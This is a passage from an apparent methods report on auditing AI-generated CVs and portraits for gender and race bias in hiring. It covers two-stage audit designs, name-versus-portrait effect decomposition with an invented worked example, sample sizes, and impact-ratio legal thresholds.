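Unlike text audits, which end with a score or a selection, a portrait audit produces a picture and no hiring decision. To learn whether the picture affects hiring, a researcher needs a second stage in which a separate evaluator sees the portrait and accepts or rejects the applicant.

*Automating Inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, tested language models in two stages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. Models then scored the CVs and suggested salaries. This design separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the later evaluation. Antipov (2026) points out in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*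 that such a process can disadvantage women twice, first through a less favourable CV and then through a lower score.

Removing direct references to gender did not make the CVs neutral, since a classifier could still identify the intended gender 81% of the time. A portrait would reveal gender far more often.

The average gap in scores between men and women across all occupations was close to zero, but women scored lower in some occupations dominated by men and higher in some dominated by women. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School puts the difference in scores at about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. A woman was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women. Asking the models to be neutral changed little,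 but asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%.

Two other audits support this pattern. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) switched the name and stated gender on more than 14,000 artificial CVs based on the Mexican labour market. Women's CVs scored higher when relabelled as men's for jobs such as truck driver, and men's CVs scored higher when relabelled as women's for jobs such as nurse. When Armstrong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about hiring, women outscored men only in occupations where most workers are women.

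A portrait audit could miss opposite gaps in the same way, for example if a generator shows men in blazers more often than women for engineers' CVs but less often for nurses' CVs. Measuring the gap for each job separately takes a large sample. With the earlier plan of 67 names per group, 50 portraits per name and ten CVs, each job has 335 portraits per group, and the margin of error for its gap is about 8 percentage points. Sorting the jobs in advance into five dominated by men and five dominated by women reduces the margin to about 5 points.

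### Adding an evaluator

In the second stage of a portrait audit, the researcher attaches each portrait to the CV it came from and asks an evaluator whether to invite the applicant. The evaluator could be a model that reads text and images or a group of recruiters, but it should not be the system that made the portraits. According to the University of Maryland (2026), Jiannan Xu and colleagues found that screening models may prefer CVs they wrote themselves. A model might also prefer its own pictures, or share the generator's associations.

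The evaluator can respond to the name on the CV as well as to the portrait. To separate the two, the researcher can show each portrait with both names. In this invented example, the figures are the percentage of applicants invited:

| | CV names Emily | CV names Lakisha |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait generated for Emily | 30% | 28% |
| Portrait generated for Lakisha | 26% | 22% |

portrait effect = ½ [(30 − 26) + (28 − 22)] = 5 points

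name effect = ½ [(30 − 28) + (26 − 22)] = 3 points

The name and portrait effects together make up the full 8-point difference between Emily with her own portrait and Lakisha with hers. An evaluator may find some of the mixed applications odd, such as a CV from Lakisha with a portrait of a white woman. Further applications with initials instead of names would show whether the portrait effect depends on that mismatch.

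The 5-point portrait effect includes the evaluator's response to the race of the person shown. To measure how much comes from clothes, the researcher can edit the portraits so that every applicant wears the same jacket. If the effect falls from 5 points to 4, clothing probably accounts for about 1 point. The image editor must leave the faces unchanged, but the three editors that Seo and colleagues tested often lightened people's skin.

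### What would count as hiring discrimination

Even a large difference between portraits may have little effect on hiring. Suppose that Emily's portraits show a blazer 24 percentage points more often than Lakisha's, and that wearing a blazer raises an applicant's chance of an invitation by 5 points. The blazers then account for a gap of

0.24 × 5 = 1.2 points

Detecting a fall from 30% to 28.8% directly would take about 23,000 applications per arm. Assigning blazers at random in the second stage is much easier, because about 1,400 applications per arm are enough to detect a 5-point effect. Multiplying the two results assumes that a blazer helps both applicants equally. That may not hold, since greater age helped men more than women in Guilbeault and colleagues' study, so the researcher should test the blazer on both applicants.

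The size of the gap also matters in law. Gaebler and colleagues explain that New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. US regulators treat a ratio of 80% or lower as a warning sign. In the example with Emily and Lakisha, the ratio is 22 ÷ 30, or 73%. If the rates were 72% and 80%, the same 8-point gap would give a ratio of 90%.

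The ratio can also depend on which cutoff the evaluator uses for a pass. When Gaebler and colleagues used GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applicants, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants if only the top rating counted as a pass, but worse if the top two ratings did. The estimates of these differences were imprecise, but a researcher should still report the result at several cutoffs.

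An experiment with a model as the evaluator shows how that model responds to the portraits. The result would apply to employers only if they used such a model, or saw the portraits themselves and responded similarly. Rooth and Weichselbaumer showed that employers respond to photographs, but those photographs came with applications for actual vacancies.

Even when an image generator makes no hiring decision, a researcher can object that it gives people called Lakisha shabbier clothes. That complaint is about how the system depicts people, so it requires no evidence about jobs. A claim of hiring discrimination, however, concerns applicants who lost an opportunity. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.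 A portrait audit could contribute to a case like that only if employers had used the tool that produced the portraits to screen the people bringing the case.
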